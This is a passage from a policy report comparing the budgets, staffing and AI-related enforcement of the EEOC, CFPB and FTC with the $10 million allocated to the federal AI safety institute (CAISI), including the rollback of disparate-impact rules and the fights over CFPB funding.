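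The office also collected the EEO-1 report, in which employers with at least 100 workers give the race and sex of their staff by job category. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to scrap the report and opened the decision to public comment until August 24, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), which urges readers to object. Losing the report would probably hurt an AI case less than losing the statisticians. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* includes an assessment that the data helped support early allegations but was rarely decisive. The reports also cover only people an employer has hired, so they leave out applicants its software rejected.

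On June 4, 2026, Lucas formalized the agency's new priorities by signing a National Enforcement Plan that replaced the one from 2023, according to Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026). The new plan prioritizes intentional discrimination and rules out EEOC lawsuits based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion the EEOC had requested. The office concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII and raise constitutional concerns. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

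Neither the opinion nor a withdrawal would change the statute. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, notes that an agency cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII. A future EEOC could enforce them again.

### The arguments for and against the change

Lucas argues that civil rights law protects individuals and guarantees them equal opportunity, not equal results for groups. In her view, her predecessors bent the law to favor some groups over others. Project 2025, a set of conservative proposals for a new administration, made the related objection, quoted in The Nation, that disparate impact "makes everything presumed illegal" unless the government grants an exception. Groups differ in many ways, so almost any test will produce some gap.

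The Justice Department's opinion also concludes that disparate-impact liability can violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Employment Law Worldview, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may treat individuals differently by race to balance its workforce. With hiring software, for example, an employer could equalize pass rates by setting a lower cutoff for one race, although Title VII has prohibited that since 1991.

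Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, replies that the law sets a sensible test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and that the law protects workers of every background. She considers it one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for these systems until Congress passes new legislation.

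Project 2025's objection does not account for the employer's defense that a tool is job-related and necessary for the business. The objection is stronger when applied to the cost of that defense, since an employer may have to pay experts to justify a fair test. A company can reduce this risk by checking its software before using it, as the EEOC's 2023 guidance advised.

The change matters more for AI than for many older hiring practices. A manager who refuses to hire women may leave emails or witnesses, but there is usually no such evidence of intent when the bias comes from a model trained on old hiring records. An agency that pursues only intentional discrimination can still bring another case like iTutorGroup, or sue an employer that chose a tool because it would exclude women. It can do little about an employer that bought biased software in good faith and never checked it.

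Disability law leaves the agency some room, since it can still act if an employer refuses an applicant's request for a different test format.

### Lawsuits and the FY2027 request

The EEOC filed 93 lawsuits in FY2025, the fewest in ten years, according to DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), though the agency itself counts 94. In FY2026 it filed about 97, plus at least a dozen actions to enforce subpoenas, according to a preliminary count by the law firm Littler (2026). At that rate, the agency files roughly one lawsuit for every 900 charges it receives.

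The EEOC had the same $455 million budget in FY2025 as the year before, so a smaller budget can't explain the low number of lawsuits that year. It had fewer people at work, though, and from January 2025 it had too few commissioners to approve large or unusual lawsuits. The commission regained a quorum in November 2025, but the number of lawsuits barely rose.

The FY2026 lawsuits focus on accommodations for disability, pregnancy and religion, according to Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year*. These cases often concern how an employer handled one worker's request, so they need far less data than a case about hiring software.

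The EEOC's FY2027 budget request includes 8% more for litigation against private employers and 16% more for technology, which suggests larger cases. In *EEOC Budget Request Points To Bigger, Data-Driven Enforcement* (2026), the Center for Workplace Compliance tells employers to expect more detailed requests for information and cases that require economists and statisticians.

The agency intends to use the money mainly for the administration's priorities, such as cases against diversity programs it considers discriminatory and against employers that prefer foreign workers over Americans. It expects the diversity cases to need expert witnesses and large sets of hiring data to show a pattern of intentional discrimination. An investigation of a biased hiring model would need much the same experts and data. If Congress approves the request, the EEOC could rebuild some of the skills it has lost,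 but it would still not use them against software that discriminates without anyone intending it.

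## The CFPB's money, staff and AI work

The CFPB's funding depends heavily on how much its director requests because, unlike the FTC and the EEOC, it does not rely on yearly appropriations. Since February 2025, its acting leadership has tried to stop requesting money and to lay off most of the staff. Courts have blocked both efforts, but almost 40% of the employees had left by July 2026. Before February 2025, the bureau was unusually well placed to check AI in lending, because it can examine a lender's model without first suspecting the lender of breaking the law.

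### How the funding formula works

The director sends a request to the Federal Reserve (the Fed) each quarter, and a cap limits the total for the year. The Congressional Research Service sets out the figures behind the cap, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the Fed's operating expenses for 2009, which were $4.98 billion. This number never changes, so the cap does not depend on what the Fed spends today.
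2. Multiply it by the percentage in the law. The original 12% gives $597.6 million. A budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, lowered the percentage to 6.5%, which gives $323.7 million.
3. Raise the result in line with the growth since FY2013 in pay and benefits for state and local government workers. By FY2025 that growth was about 38%, so the cap was $823 million under the old percentage and $446 million under the new one.

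Congress considered deeper cuts. The House passed a version with a cap of $249 million. In the Senate, Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott first proposed 0%, which would have left the bureau with no regular funding. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for budget bills, and Scott changed the figure to 6.5%.

| Fiscal year | Cap | Transferred to the CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $751 million | $721 million |
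| 2024 | $785 million | $729.4 million |
| 2025 | $823 million, cut to $446 million in July 2025 | $494 million |
| 2026 | About $467 million | $220.8 million in the first three quarters |

The figure for the FY2023 transfer comes from an earlier edition of the same report by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The FY2025 transfers exceed the new cap because Rohit Chopra, the director until February 2025, requested all $494 million in the first two quarters, when the old cap applied.

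The lower cap probably did not limit the bureau in FY2026. After three quarters it could still have requested about $246 million, more than three times its previous quarterly request. The cap would matter more to a future director who wanted to rebuild the bureau, since in FY2024 it received over $260 million more than the FY2026 cap allows.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director after Chopra. In November 2025 he wrote to the president and Congress that complying with a court order protecting the bureau's operations would take $677.5 million, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Tells President, Congress*. He compared the new cap with $785 million under the old percentage, but that was the cap for FY2024. The old percentage would have allowed about $862 million in FY2026.

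The bureau can keep money it does not spend, and it puts the penalties it collects in a separate fund. That fund held $422 million in September 2025, but the bureau uses it mainly to compensate victims when the company at fault cannot repay them. It cannot use the fund to pay examiners.

### The Supreme Court ruling and the dispute over earnings

Lenders' trade groups argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional because it let the bureau avoid Congress's control of spending. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7 to 2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. The Court held that a law counts as an appropriation if it authorizes spending from a specified source for specified purposes, so Congress does not have to vote on the amount every year.

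A second challenge concerned a different part of the law, under which the transfers come from the Fed's "combined earnings." The Fed collects interest on its bonds, but it has recently paid out more in interest and other expenses than it takes in. Suppose it collects $100 and pays out $110. The Fed then has $100 from which to fund the bureau if "earnings" means revenue, but nothing if it means profit.

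Companies sued by the CFPB, including the payday lender Ace Cash Express, used the second reading to seek dismissal. The bureau dropped its case against Ace in April 2025. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted the same reading that November, and the bureau's leadership then relied on it.

The CFPB's FY2025 performance report describes the agency's funding cap as 6.5% of the Fed's combined earnings. Under the statute, the money comes from those earnings, but the cap is a percentage of the Fed's 2009 expenses.

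On December 30, 2025, federal judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the administration's reading and required the bureau to keep seeking funds. Vought requested $145 million in January 2026 and $75.8 million in March. In September, another judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional, after two others had reached similar decisions, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026).

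The administration's reading of "earnings" as profit fits poorly with what the Fed and Congress did, although the word often does mean profit in business. The Fed continued the transfers under Chopra while the Fed was losing money. Congress lowered the cap in July 2025, during those losses, which would have made little immediate difference if the bureau was already barred from receiving anything.

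### Attempts to shrink the bureau

President Trump fired Chopra in February 2025. Vought soon told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money that year because its reserves were "excessive." The bureau's uncommitted balance fell from about $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September.

Vought planned to keep only 207 employees. In the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024 – December 2025*, he calls the bureau he inherited an "over-bloated behemoth" that imposed costs on consumers and reduced their choices. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Jackson issued an injunction to keep the administration from dismantling the bureau. An appeals panel later dissolved the injunction but delayed the effect of its decision, and the union asked the full court to hear the case.

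While the case continued, the bureau proposed a new plan that would keep 556 people. In June 2026 the appeals court upheld the injunction (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*) and sent the new plan to the district judge to review first (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*).

Berry says the plan would cut nearly two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360 says around half. They seem to be measuring from different dates. Keeping 556 people would cut about two-thirds of the roughly 1,700 employees the bureau had in early 2025, but 53% of the 1,174 it had in March 2026.

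In July 2026 the bureau and the union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and the judge approved the agreement (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump had nominated Brian Johnson for the job, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Johnson told senators he had an "open mind" about how many employees the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). The Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on September 17 to advance his nomination, and Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry he would oversee (Reuters 2026, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*).

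The bureau shrank even though the injunction blocked the layoffs. It had 1,758 employees near the end of FY2024 and 1,421 a year later. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published on December 1, 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor, counts 679 departures between January 2025 and July 2026, all through retirement or voluntary separation. That would leave slightly more than 1,000 people.

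The bureau's work has shrunk more than its staff. It closed 83% of its open examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it has started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. It says the changes reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. It also plans to leave more supervision to the states where they have "ample authority," but has not said which companies that covers. The bureau did not answer when GAO asked about trends in supervision.

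### How an examiner checks a credit model

The CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage companies, payday lenders and some other firms. Its examiners can ask for a company's internal records as part of a routine review. The FTC and the EEOC have no comparable examination program, so they usually need a complaint or some other reason to investigate.

Under Chopra, the bureau hired technologists to work with its examiners, lawyers and economists. Erie Meyer, its chief technologist, left in February 2025. The bureau's accounts divide spending by type and by division, so they do not show how much went to AI.

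Suppose a credit card company uses a model with hundreds of inputs to decide whom to approve. An examiner could check it as follows:

1. **Get the model and the data.** The examiner asks for the list of inputs, the company's own tests and the records of past applications, including the ones it rejected.
2. **Estimate who applied.** Lenders generally may not ask card applicants about their race. The bureau's economists estimate it from surnames and addresses, which is too imprecise to classify one person but can reveal a difference between large groups.
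3. **Compare outcomes.** The team checks whether similar applicants from different groups have different approval rates, credit limits or prices.
4. **Find the cause.** They identify the inputs that produce the gap and ask what each one adds to the prediction of who will repay.
5. **Look for a better version.** They change the inputs or their weights and test whether another model predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap.
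6. **Check the explanations.** They compare the reasons the company gave rejected applicants with the factors that lowered their scores.

The fifth step can matter most. For example, a company's current model might approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, with 5% of approved borrowers defaulting, while an alternative would approve 58% and 48%, with 5.1% defaulting. The company would need a good reason to keep the current model, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

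In January 2025, the CFPB described its examinations of lenders' models in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technology. Examiners had found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants in some credit card lenders' models, and some models used more than 1,000 inputs. Bureau staff used open-source software to build alternative models, and their results suggested that lenders could reduce disparities without losing much accuracy. The bureau told lenders to look for such alternatives themselves.

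Examinations are confidential, and a company can fix a problem without a lawsuit or a public announcement. Counting the bureau's AI lawsuits therefore misses much of what it did before 2025. Confidentiality also makes the loss of examinations hard for outsiders to see.

### Rules, research and cases on AI

The bureau's best-known AI case concerned Hello Digit, an app that used an algorithm to move money automatically from customers' checking accounts into savings. The company promised that the transfers would not cause overdrafts and that it would reimburse customers if they did. According to the CFPB's August 2022 order, the algorithm caused overdrafts and the company often refused to reimburse customers. It had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. Hello Digit agreed to compensate customers and pay a $2.7 million penalty.

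In this case the bureau compared a promise with what the software did, as the FTC had in its cases about exaggerated accuracy. It did not have to explain why the algorithm had misjudged a customer's balance.

Other cases involved automated fraud-detection systems, which were simpler than a modern language model but could still cut people off from money they needed for rent. In July 2022 Bank of America agreed to pay the bureau a $100 million penalty after a faulty filter froze the accounts of people receiving unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. That December the bureau reached a $3.7 billion settlement with Wells Fargo, mostly over car loans, mortgages and account fees. The bureau also alleged that an automated filter had wrongly led the bank to freeze customers' accounts.

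In June 2023 the bureau published *Chatbots in consumer finance*. It estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 and noted that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Many of these chatbots followed fixed rules, though some banks were adopting language models. The bureau warned that customers could get wrong answers or get stuck in a loop without reaching a person. A chatbot could also fail to recognize that a customer was disputing a charge, and banks can have a legal duty to investigate such disputes. The report created no new obligations.

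The bureau and five other federal agencies also wrote a rule on automated valuation models, which estimate the price of a home from data such as recent sales nearby. An estimate that is too low can prevent a family from refinancing, and one that is too high can leave a buyer with an excessive loan. The agencies finalized the rule in 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. Mortgage lenders that use these models must have controls that:

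- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of the data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- require random testing of samples
- comply with anti-discrimination law

Congress had required the first four controls in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the agencies added the fifth. The rule lets each lender decide how to meet these standards, so its effect depends partly on whether examiners check compliance.

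In an October 2024 circular, the bureau also applied credit-reporting law to employment, telling employers that they may need a worker's permission before using some outside companies' algorithmic scores in hiring or promotion decisions. It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with other guidance.

### Explaining a denial

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that deny credit to explain why in an adverse-action notice. The notice can help applicants correct a mistake or improve their chances next time, and it can expose a lender that is using an improper factor.

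In May 2022, the CFPB issued a circular, a public statement of how it and other agencies should apply the law. The bureau said that a lender cannot lawfully use a model to reject people if the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a denial, however complex the model is.

A second circular, in September 2023, covered the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for denying credit, such as insufficient income. The bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the form if it was not the real one, especially when their models use data that people would not expect to affect their credit.

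The table shows how a lender using a simple scoring system might identify its reasons for rejecting an applicant. It compares the applicant's points with the average for people who barely passed, which is one of the methods the official commentary on Regulation B accepts.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts in the past six months | 20 | 65 | 45 |
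| Occupation | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Income | 80 | 78 | None |

A notice that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason for rejection is inadequate. The lender may expect people in the applicant's occupation to earn less in the future, but this applicant scored above average on income. The applicant might look for a better-paid job in the same occupation and be rejected again. "You did not reach our minimum score" is also inadequate, because it does not identify what lowered the score.

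A notice would pass if it read, "Your checking account was overdrawn four times in the past six months. Your occupation is seasonal farm work." The applicant can check both facts. The lender does not have to publish its model or explain why either fact makes a borrower riskier.

Identifying the reasons for a credit decision is harder with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Overdrafts might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and very little for someone with a long one. Lenders use software to estimate how much each input contributed, but two methods can rank the reasons differently. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB acknowledged that these after-the-fact explanations may be inaccurate and left lenders responsible for checking them.

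A lender's duty to explain a credit denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a section of Regulation B. It does not depend on the bureau's circulars, which only give the bureau's interpretation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the bureau left that section unchanged when it revised the regulation in April 2026. A lender that gives a false reason can still be breaking the law, although the bureau is now less likely to find out.

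### The narrower rule on discrimination

The April 2026 revision of Regulation B eliminated the disparate-impact test, which had been in the regulation since 1977. This removed the legal basis for much of the bureau's work on biased credit models. An examiner now has no reason to demand a fairer model solely because the current one produces unequal results.

The bureau can still act against intentional discrimination, but intent may be impossible to prove for a model with 1,000 inputs that nobody selected by hand. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) says discrimination claims will need evidence such as emails and other internal documents. Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers warned the bureau that the change would make cases much harder to bring as lenders rely more on AI.

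Vought presented the rule as part of the administration's effort to end race-based policies. The credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The bureau's legal argument is that the credit act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no such text.

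NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that Congress modeled the credit act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already recognized disparate impact. A Senate report from the time supports this view, and federal agencies under both parties shared it for decades. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposing it, and adopted it largely unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

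The bureau has a reasonable argument from the text, but the law's history better supports its opponents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so courts do not have to accept either the old interpretation or the new one. A court could therefore restore disparate-impact claims even if a future director did nothing.

The revision also affects AI used before anyone applies for a loan. Regulation B used to cover any "acts or practices" that might discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. It now covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a denial or worse terms. If an advertising algorithm never shows people in Black neighborhoods a good mortgage offer, they receive no statement for the rule to cover. NCLC expects more of this "digital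 redlining," though people may still be able to challenge it in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act.

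## The sums on a common scale

In FY2024 the AI Safety Institute could receive up to $10 million, while the FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB together had $1.61 billion, about 160 times as much. This comparison is misleading because the institute works only on AI and the three agencies spend most of their money on other things. The FTC reviews mergers and runs the Do Not Call registry. The EEOC will spend $64.5 million in FY2026 on hearing discrimination complaints from federal employees. A fair comparison would use only the part of each agency's budget that goes to AI, but none of the three reports that amount.

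Comparing whole agencies on both sides doesn't help either. NIST received $1.18 billion in FY2026, excluding projects that members of Congress picked, according to Gates and Szakal. Very little of that pays for testing advanced AI models.

### The missing figure for AI enforcement

The FTC divides its consumer protection budget by subject and the EEOC sorts its charges by statute, so neither has a category for AI. The closest thing to an AI budget line is the FTC's money for the Take It Down Act, the law on intimate images posted without consent. The FY2026 appropriation requires the FTC to spend at least $10 million on it, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). Only part of that money concerns AI, because the act covers real photographs as well as deepfakes. CAISI's allocation is also $10 million,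 but Congress set that amount as a maximum.

Government-wide audits don't show what agencies spend on AI enforcement, because they look at how agencies use AI themselves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 requirements that apply across the government, such as a duty to publish an AI strategy. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counts 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how agencies buy AI. An inventory of AI uses could include a chatbot that answers the EEOC's phone inquiries, but not an investigation of an employer's hiring software. No government-wide estimate of spending on AI enforcement has been found.

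### Three ways to count enforcement capacity

Counting an agency's whole budget greatly overstates its AI work. The measure has some logic because the FTC could move most of its consumer protection lawyers to AI cases without a new appropriation. But a budget does not show whether an agency is willing to use its powers. The EEOC stopped investigating disparate impact between FY2024 and FY2026, although its funding fell by only 4% in that time.

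Counting only technologists comes closer to measuring expertise in AI. In 2023 the FTC planned to hire about 12 people for its Office of Technology, which would roughly double its in-house technologists, according to Popular Science. That suggests a total of about 24. The CFPB lost around 20 technologists in early 2025, Feiner reports in *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*. IFP estimates that technical staff at CAISI cost $350,000 per person. At that rate, the FTC's group would cost $8.4 million a year and the CFPB's $7 million, both less than the institute's $10 million.

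The current numbers are probably lower. The FTC dismissed around a dozen employees in early 2025, including some from its Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). In February 2026 the agency was bringing in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians, but its inspector general mentions no new technologists.

Counting technologists leaves out the lawyers and investigators who do most of the work on a case, as well as the EEOC's statisticians and labor economists. But it overstates AI work to the extent that technologists spend their time on data breaches or online tracking.

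**Share of caseload.** If 10% of an agency's cases involve AI, one can assume that AI takes 10% of its enforcement budget. This method is based on the agency's actual cases, but it treats them all as equally expensive. The FTC's lawsuit against Amazon, which ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, surely took more work than its order against Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector.

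A caseload count also misses work that never becomes a public case, such as the CFPB's confidential examinations. Some AI cases may not look like AI cases. Charlotte Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, said that rejected applicants may "have no idea" that software was responsible, according to TechTarget. The agency was training investigators to look for clues, such as a rejection that arrived at 2 a.m. or five minutes after the application. The count also depends on how AI is defined. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, whose software allegedly rejected older applicants, may not have involved AI in the legal sense.

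### A break-even test

Nobody knows how much the agencies spend on AI, so it is easier to ask how much of their work AI would have to take up before they spent more on it than the institute's $10 million.

The FTC assigns $213.2 million to consumer protection at the FY2025 funding level, and $10 million is 4.7% of that. It reports 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court that year and nine in its own administrative process, or 49 in total. The break-even point is 4.7% of those 49 cases, or 2.3 cases.

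Six of the FTC's known AI cases began in FY2025: Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado and Air AI. The match with the 49 complaints is approximate, because the FTC can announce an administrative case in one fiscal year and issue the final complaint in the next. Six is about 12% of 49, which would put AI spending at $26 million.

AI cases may be cheaper than average because companies often settle them quickly. But the FTC's AI spending would fall below $10 million only if they cost less than two-fifths of the average. Leaving out the $86.8 million that consumer protection spends on support raises the break-even point to about four cases, but the result still holds.

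DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) lists 13 cases about false or unsupported AI claims from the start of 2024 to May 2026, a similar rate of more than five a year. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC therefore probably spends more on AI than CAISI receives in appropriations, but most of that money goes to policing advertising. Very little pays for cases like the one against Rite Aid, in which an AI system allegedly harmed the people it was used on.

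Whether the FTC's spending on AI enforcement matches NIST's funding depends on which NIST figure one uses. IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million by including money from the Technology Modernization Fund. The FTC's six AI cases would still be enough to match that, since it would need between three and four. They would not be enough to match the $55 million that Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI work in FY2026, which would require about 13 of the 49 complaints to involve AI.

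For the EEOC, $10 million is about 3% of the $334.9 million it has for private-sector enforcement in FY2026. The same share is roughly 2,600 of the 88,201 charges it expects, or three of the 94 lawsuits it filed in FY2025. The agency has settled one lawsuit over automated hiring, which it filed in 2022, and is not known to have filed another since. Measured by lawsuits, its AI enforcement therefore falls short of $10 million.

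Charges are harder to judge because the EEOC doesn't publish how many involve AI. It spends an average of about $3,800 per charge, far too little for a statistical study of a hiring model. If an AI investigation cost 100 times the average, 26 of them would cost about $10 million. The agency could conceivably have reached that number before 2025, but it is much less likely to do so now because it has closed its disparate-impact investigations.

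To match the institute's $10 million in FY2024, the CFPB needed a smaller share of its funding, 1.4%, which is equivalent to about 24 of its 1,758 employees. The bureau had around 20 technologists, and some of its examiners and economists also tested lenders' models, so it may well have spent more on AI than the institute could. It probably spends less now that it has closed most of its examinations.

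### What $10 million buys in staff

The EEOC has $314.1 million for the pay and benefits of 1,803 full-time equivalents (FTE) in FY2026, or about $174,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 57 people, more than half the number of investigators the agency lost in FY2025. The FTC requested $282.2 million for 1,183 FTE in FY2027, or about $239,000 each, so $10 million would pay for about 42. The FTC's whole privacy and identity protection group has 71.

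At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, $10 million would support about 29 technical staff at CAISI. This estimate is much higher than the EEOC and FTC figures, but it includes overhead such as buildings and administration, while theirs cover only pay and benefits.

The gap mostly disappears when the figures cover similar costs. The new staff in NIST's FY2027 request would cost about $203,000 each in pay and benefits, so $10 million would pay for 49, which is between the FTC and EEOC numbers for the same costs. The total budget per employee is about $361,000 at the FTC and $241,000 at the EEOC, so $10 million would support 28 people at the FTC and 41 at the EEOC, compared with IFP's figure of 29 at CAISI.

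CAISI also needs to pay for computing and outside research, which IFP counts separately. NIST's requested increase of $16 million would support 25 FTE in its first year, or about $640,000 per FTE, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $10 million would support only about 16 FTE. However, the first-year figure overstates the continuing cost per FTE because some of the new positions would still be empty.

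### FY2024 and FY2026 compared

The last column shows what share of each body's FY2026 funding equals $10 million.

| Body | FY2024 funding | FY2026 funding | FY2024 staff | FY2026 staff | $10 million as a share of FY2026 funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Not published separately | Not published separately | 100% |
| FTC | $425.7 million | $383.6 million | 1,292 FTE | 1,100 FTE (requested) | 2.6% |
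| EEOC | $455 million | $435.4 million | About 2,250 FTE | 1,803 FTE (estimate) | 2.3% |
| CFPB | $729.4 million | $272.5 million | 1,758 employees | Slightly more than 1,000 employees in July 2026 | 3.7% |

The FTC's staff figure for FY2024 comes from its table of past budgets. The CFPB's funding for FY2026 includes the $51.7 million it requested from the Federal Reserve for the last quarter. In that request, its acting director wrote that the bureau could do its work with "a significantly smaller budget" and was asking for the money to comply with a court order. The bureau also began the year with $115 million in uncommitted reserves, so it could spend more than the table shows.

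The three enforcement agencies together had about a third less funding in FY2026 than in FY2024, and the CFPB accounts for 88% of the drop. CAISI's $10 million rose from 0.6% to 0.9% of their combined funding, entirely because their budgets shrank.

### Why the outputs do not cancel out

It would be wrong to subtract one body's results from another's, even with perfect figures for AI spending, because NIST counts CAISI's published reports, while the FTC counts complaints, court orders and money. The FTC returned $317.7 million to consumers in FY2025, more than its whole consumer protection budget. CAISI returns no money to consumers because its job does not include doing so.

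The cost per result can be misleading too. The requested increase of $16 million would pay for four more CAISI reports in 2027, or about $4 million each. Dividing the FTC's consumer protection budget by its 49 complaints gives about $4.4 million each. These similar figures don't mean that a report is worth about as much as a complaint, because the money also pays for other work in both cases and the results serve different purposes.

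A consent order is a settlement that binds a particular company and can force it to refund its customers. A CAISI evaluation isn't binding, but other agencies and developers can learn from it about a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. For example, an evaluation can test whether a new model can help someone build a chemical weapon, which consent orders can't show.

Results also vary in how long they last. A count of results for 2024 would include the order against Rytr, which the FTC set aside a year later. An evaluation can lose much of its value when a developer releases a new model.

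Reliable test methods could still help enforcement by making it easier to prove cases like the FTC's against Workado, which relied on independent testing. But CAISI concentrates on the most advanced general-purpose models and on national security. The EEOC and the CFPB would need tests of specific hiring tools and credit models, using data about the people those systems rejected.

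## Whether the money came from a shared pool

The budget record gives little support to the idea that enforcement money paid for AI testing. CAISI's $10 million is small beside the enforcement agencies' budgets, though it could still have come out of them. Of the three agencies, only the EEOC competes with NIST under the same subcommittee ceiling. The EEOC's funding stayed level in FY2024, when Congress first funded the AI Safety Institute, and fell in FY2026, when CAISI's allocation didn't change. Competition could still occur in ways that budgets don't record.

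### The claim and the replies

The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is older than the institute. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, criticized an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm companies were already causing. That June, an editorial in Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity hinders effective regulation of the damage AI does now.

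Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite view in May 2023, saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of the disagreement in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms.

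These arguments are about attention and regulation. The 2023 critics could not have accused the institute of taking money from the FTC, the EEOC or the CFPB, because the Commerce Department did not announce the institute until that November. A survey of the public also can't show how appropriators divide a budget.

Applied to budgets, the argument could mean that Congress moved money from enforcement to AI testing. A weaker reading is that the two compete for a limited sum, so funding one makes funding for the other less likely, even if nobody intends a trade.

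Supporters of CAISI have asked for more money without proposing cuts to the enforcement agencies. Twenty-six organizations urged House appropriators in April 2026 to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two groups that work on consumer and digital rights, Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute. They proposed no cuts elsewhere and did not mention the EEOC.

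The weaker claim may still be true. The letter went to the leaders of the subcommittee that also writes the EEOC's budget. When the subcommittee's total spending is capped, people who ask for an increase without saying what to cut leave that choice to the subcommittee.

### The CFPB and the FTC

The CFPB is the easiest case because it shares no appropriation with NIST. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set in law. When Congress lowered that cap in July 2025, the subcommittee that funds NIST gained no room under its own spending limit. The NIST unit's allocation was $10 million before the change and up to $10 million afterward.

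The FTC and NIST are in different spending bills and share only the overall total. Moving $10 million from the FTC to CAISI would take several decisions:

1. The full committee would lower the ceiling for the FSGG bill and raise the one for the CJS bill.
2. The FSGG subcommittee would cut the FTC instead of the Treasury Department, the courts or another agency in its bill.
3. The CJS subcommittee would give the extra money to NIST instead of, say, the FBI or NASA.
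4. The negotiators would direct NIST to use it for CAISI.

Each step is possible, but the sums are tiny at the level where the two bills compete for money. $10 million is 0.04% of the House committee's $25.3 billion FY2027 ceiling for the FSGG bill.

The FTC can lose money to other agencies even though merger fees cover most of its budget. The fees companies pay don't depend on how much the FTC may spend, so a $10 million cut to its total would normally reduce the General Fund's share by the full $10 million, leaving that money available for other agencies.

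The FTC's budget fell by $42.1 million in FY2026, the cut its leadership had asked Congress to make. CAISI's allocation stayed the same that year, so none of the money funded an increase for CAISI.

### The EEOC and NIST, year by year

The EEOC does share a ceiling with NIST, so a trade between them would show up as opposite movements in their budgets.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | NIST research without earmarks | AI Safety Institute or CAISI | EEOC |
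|---|---|---|---|---|
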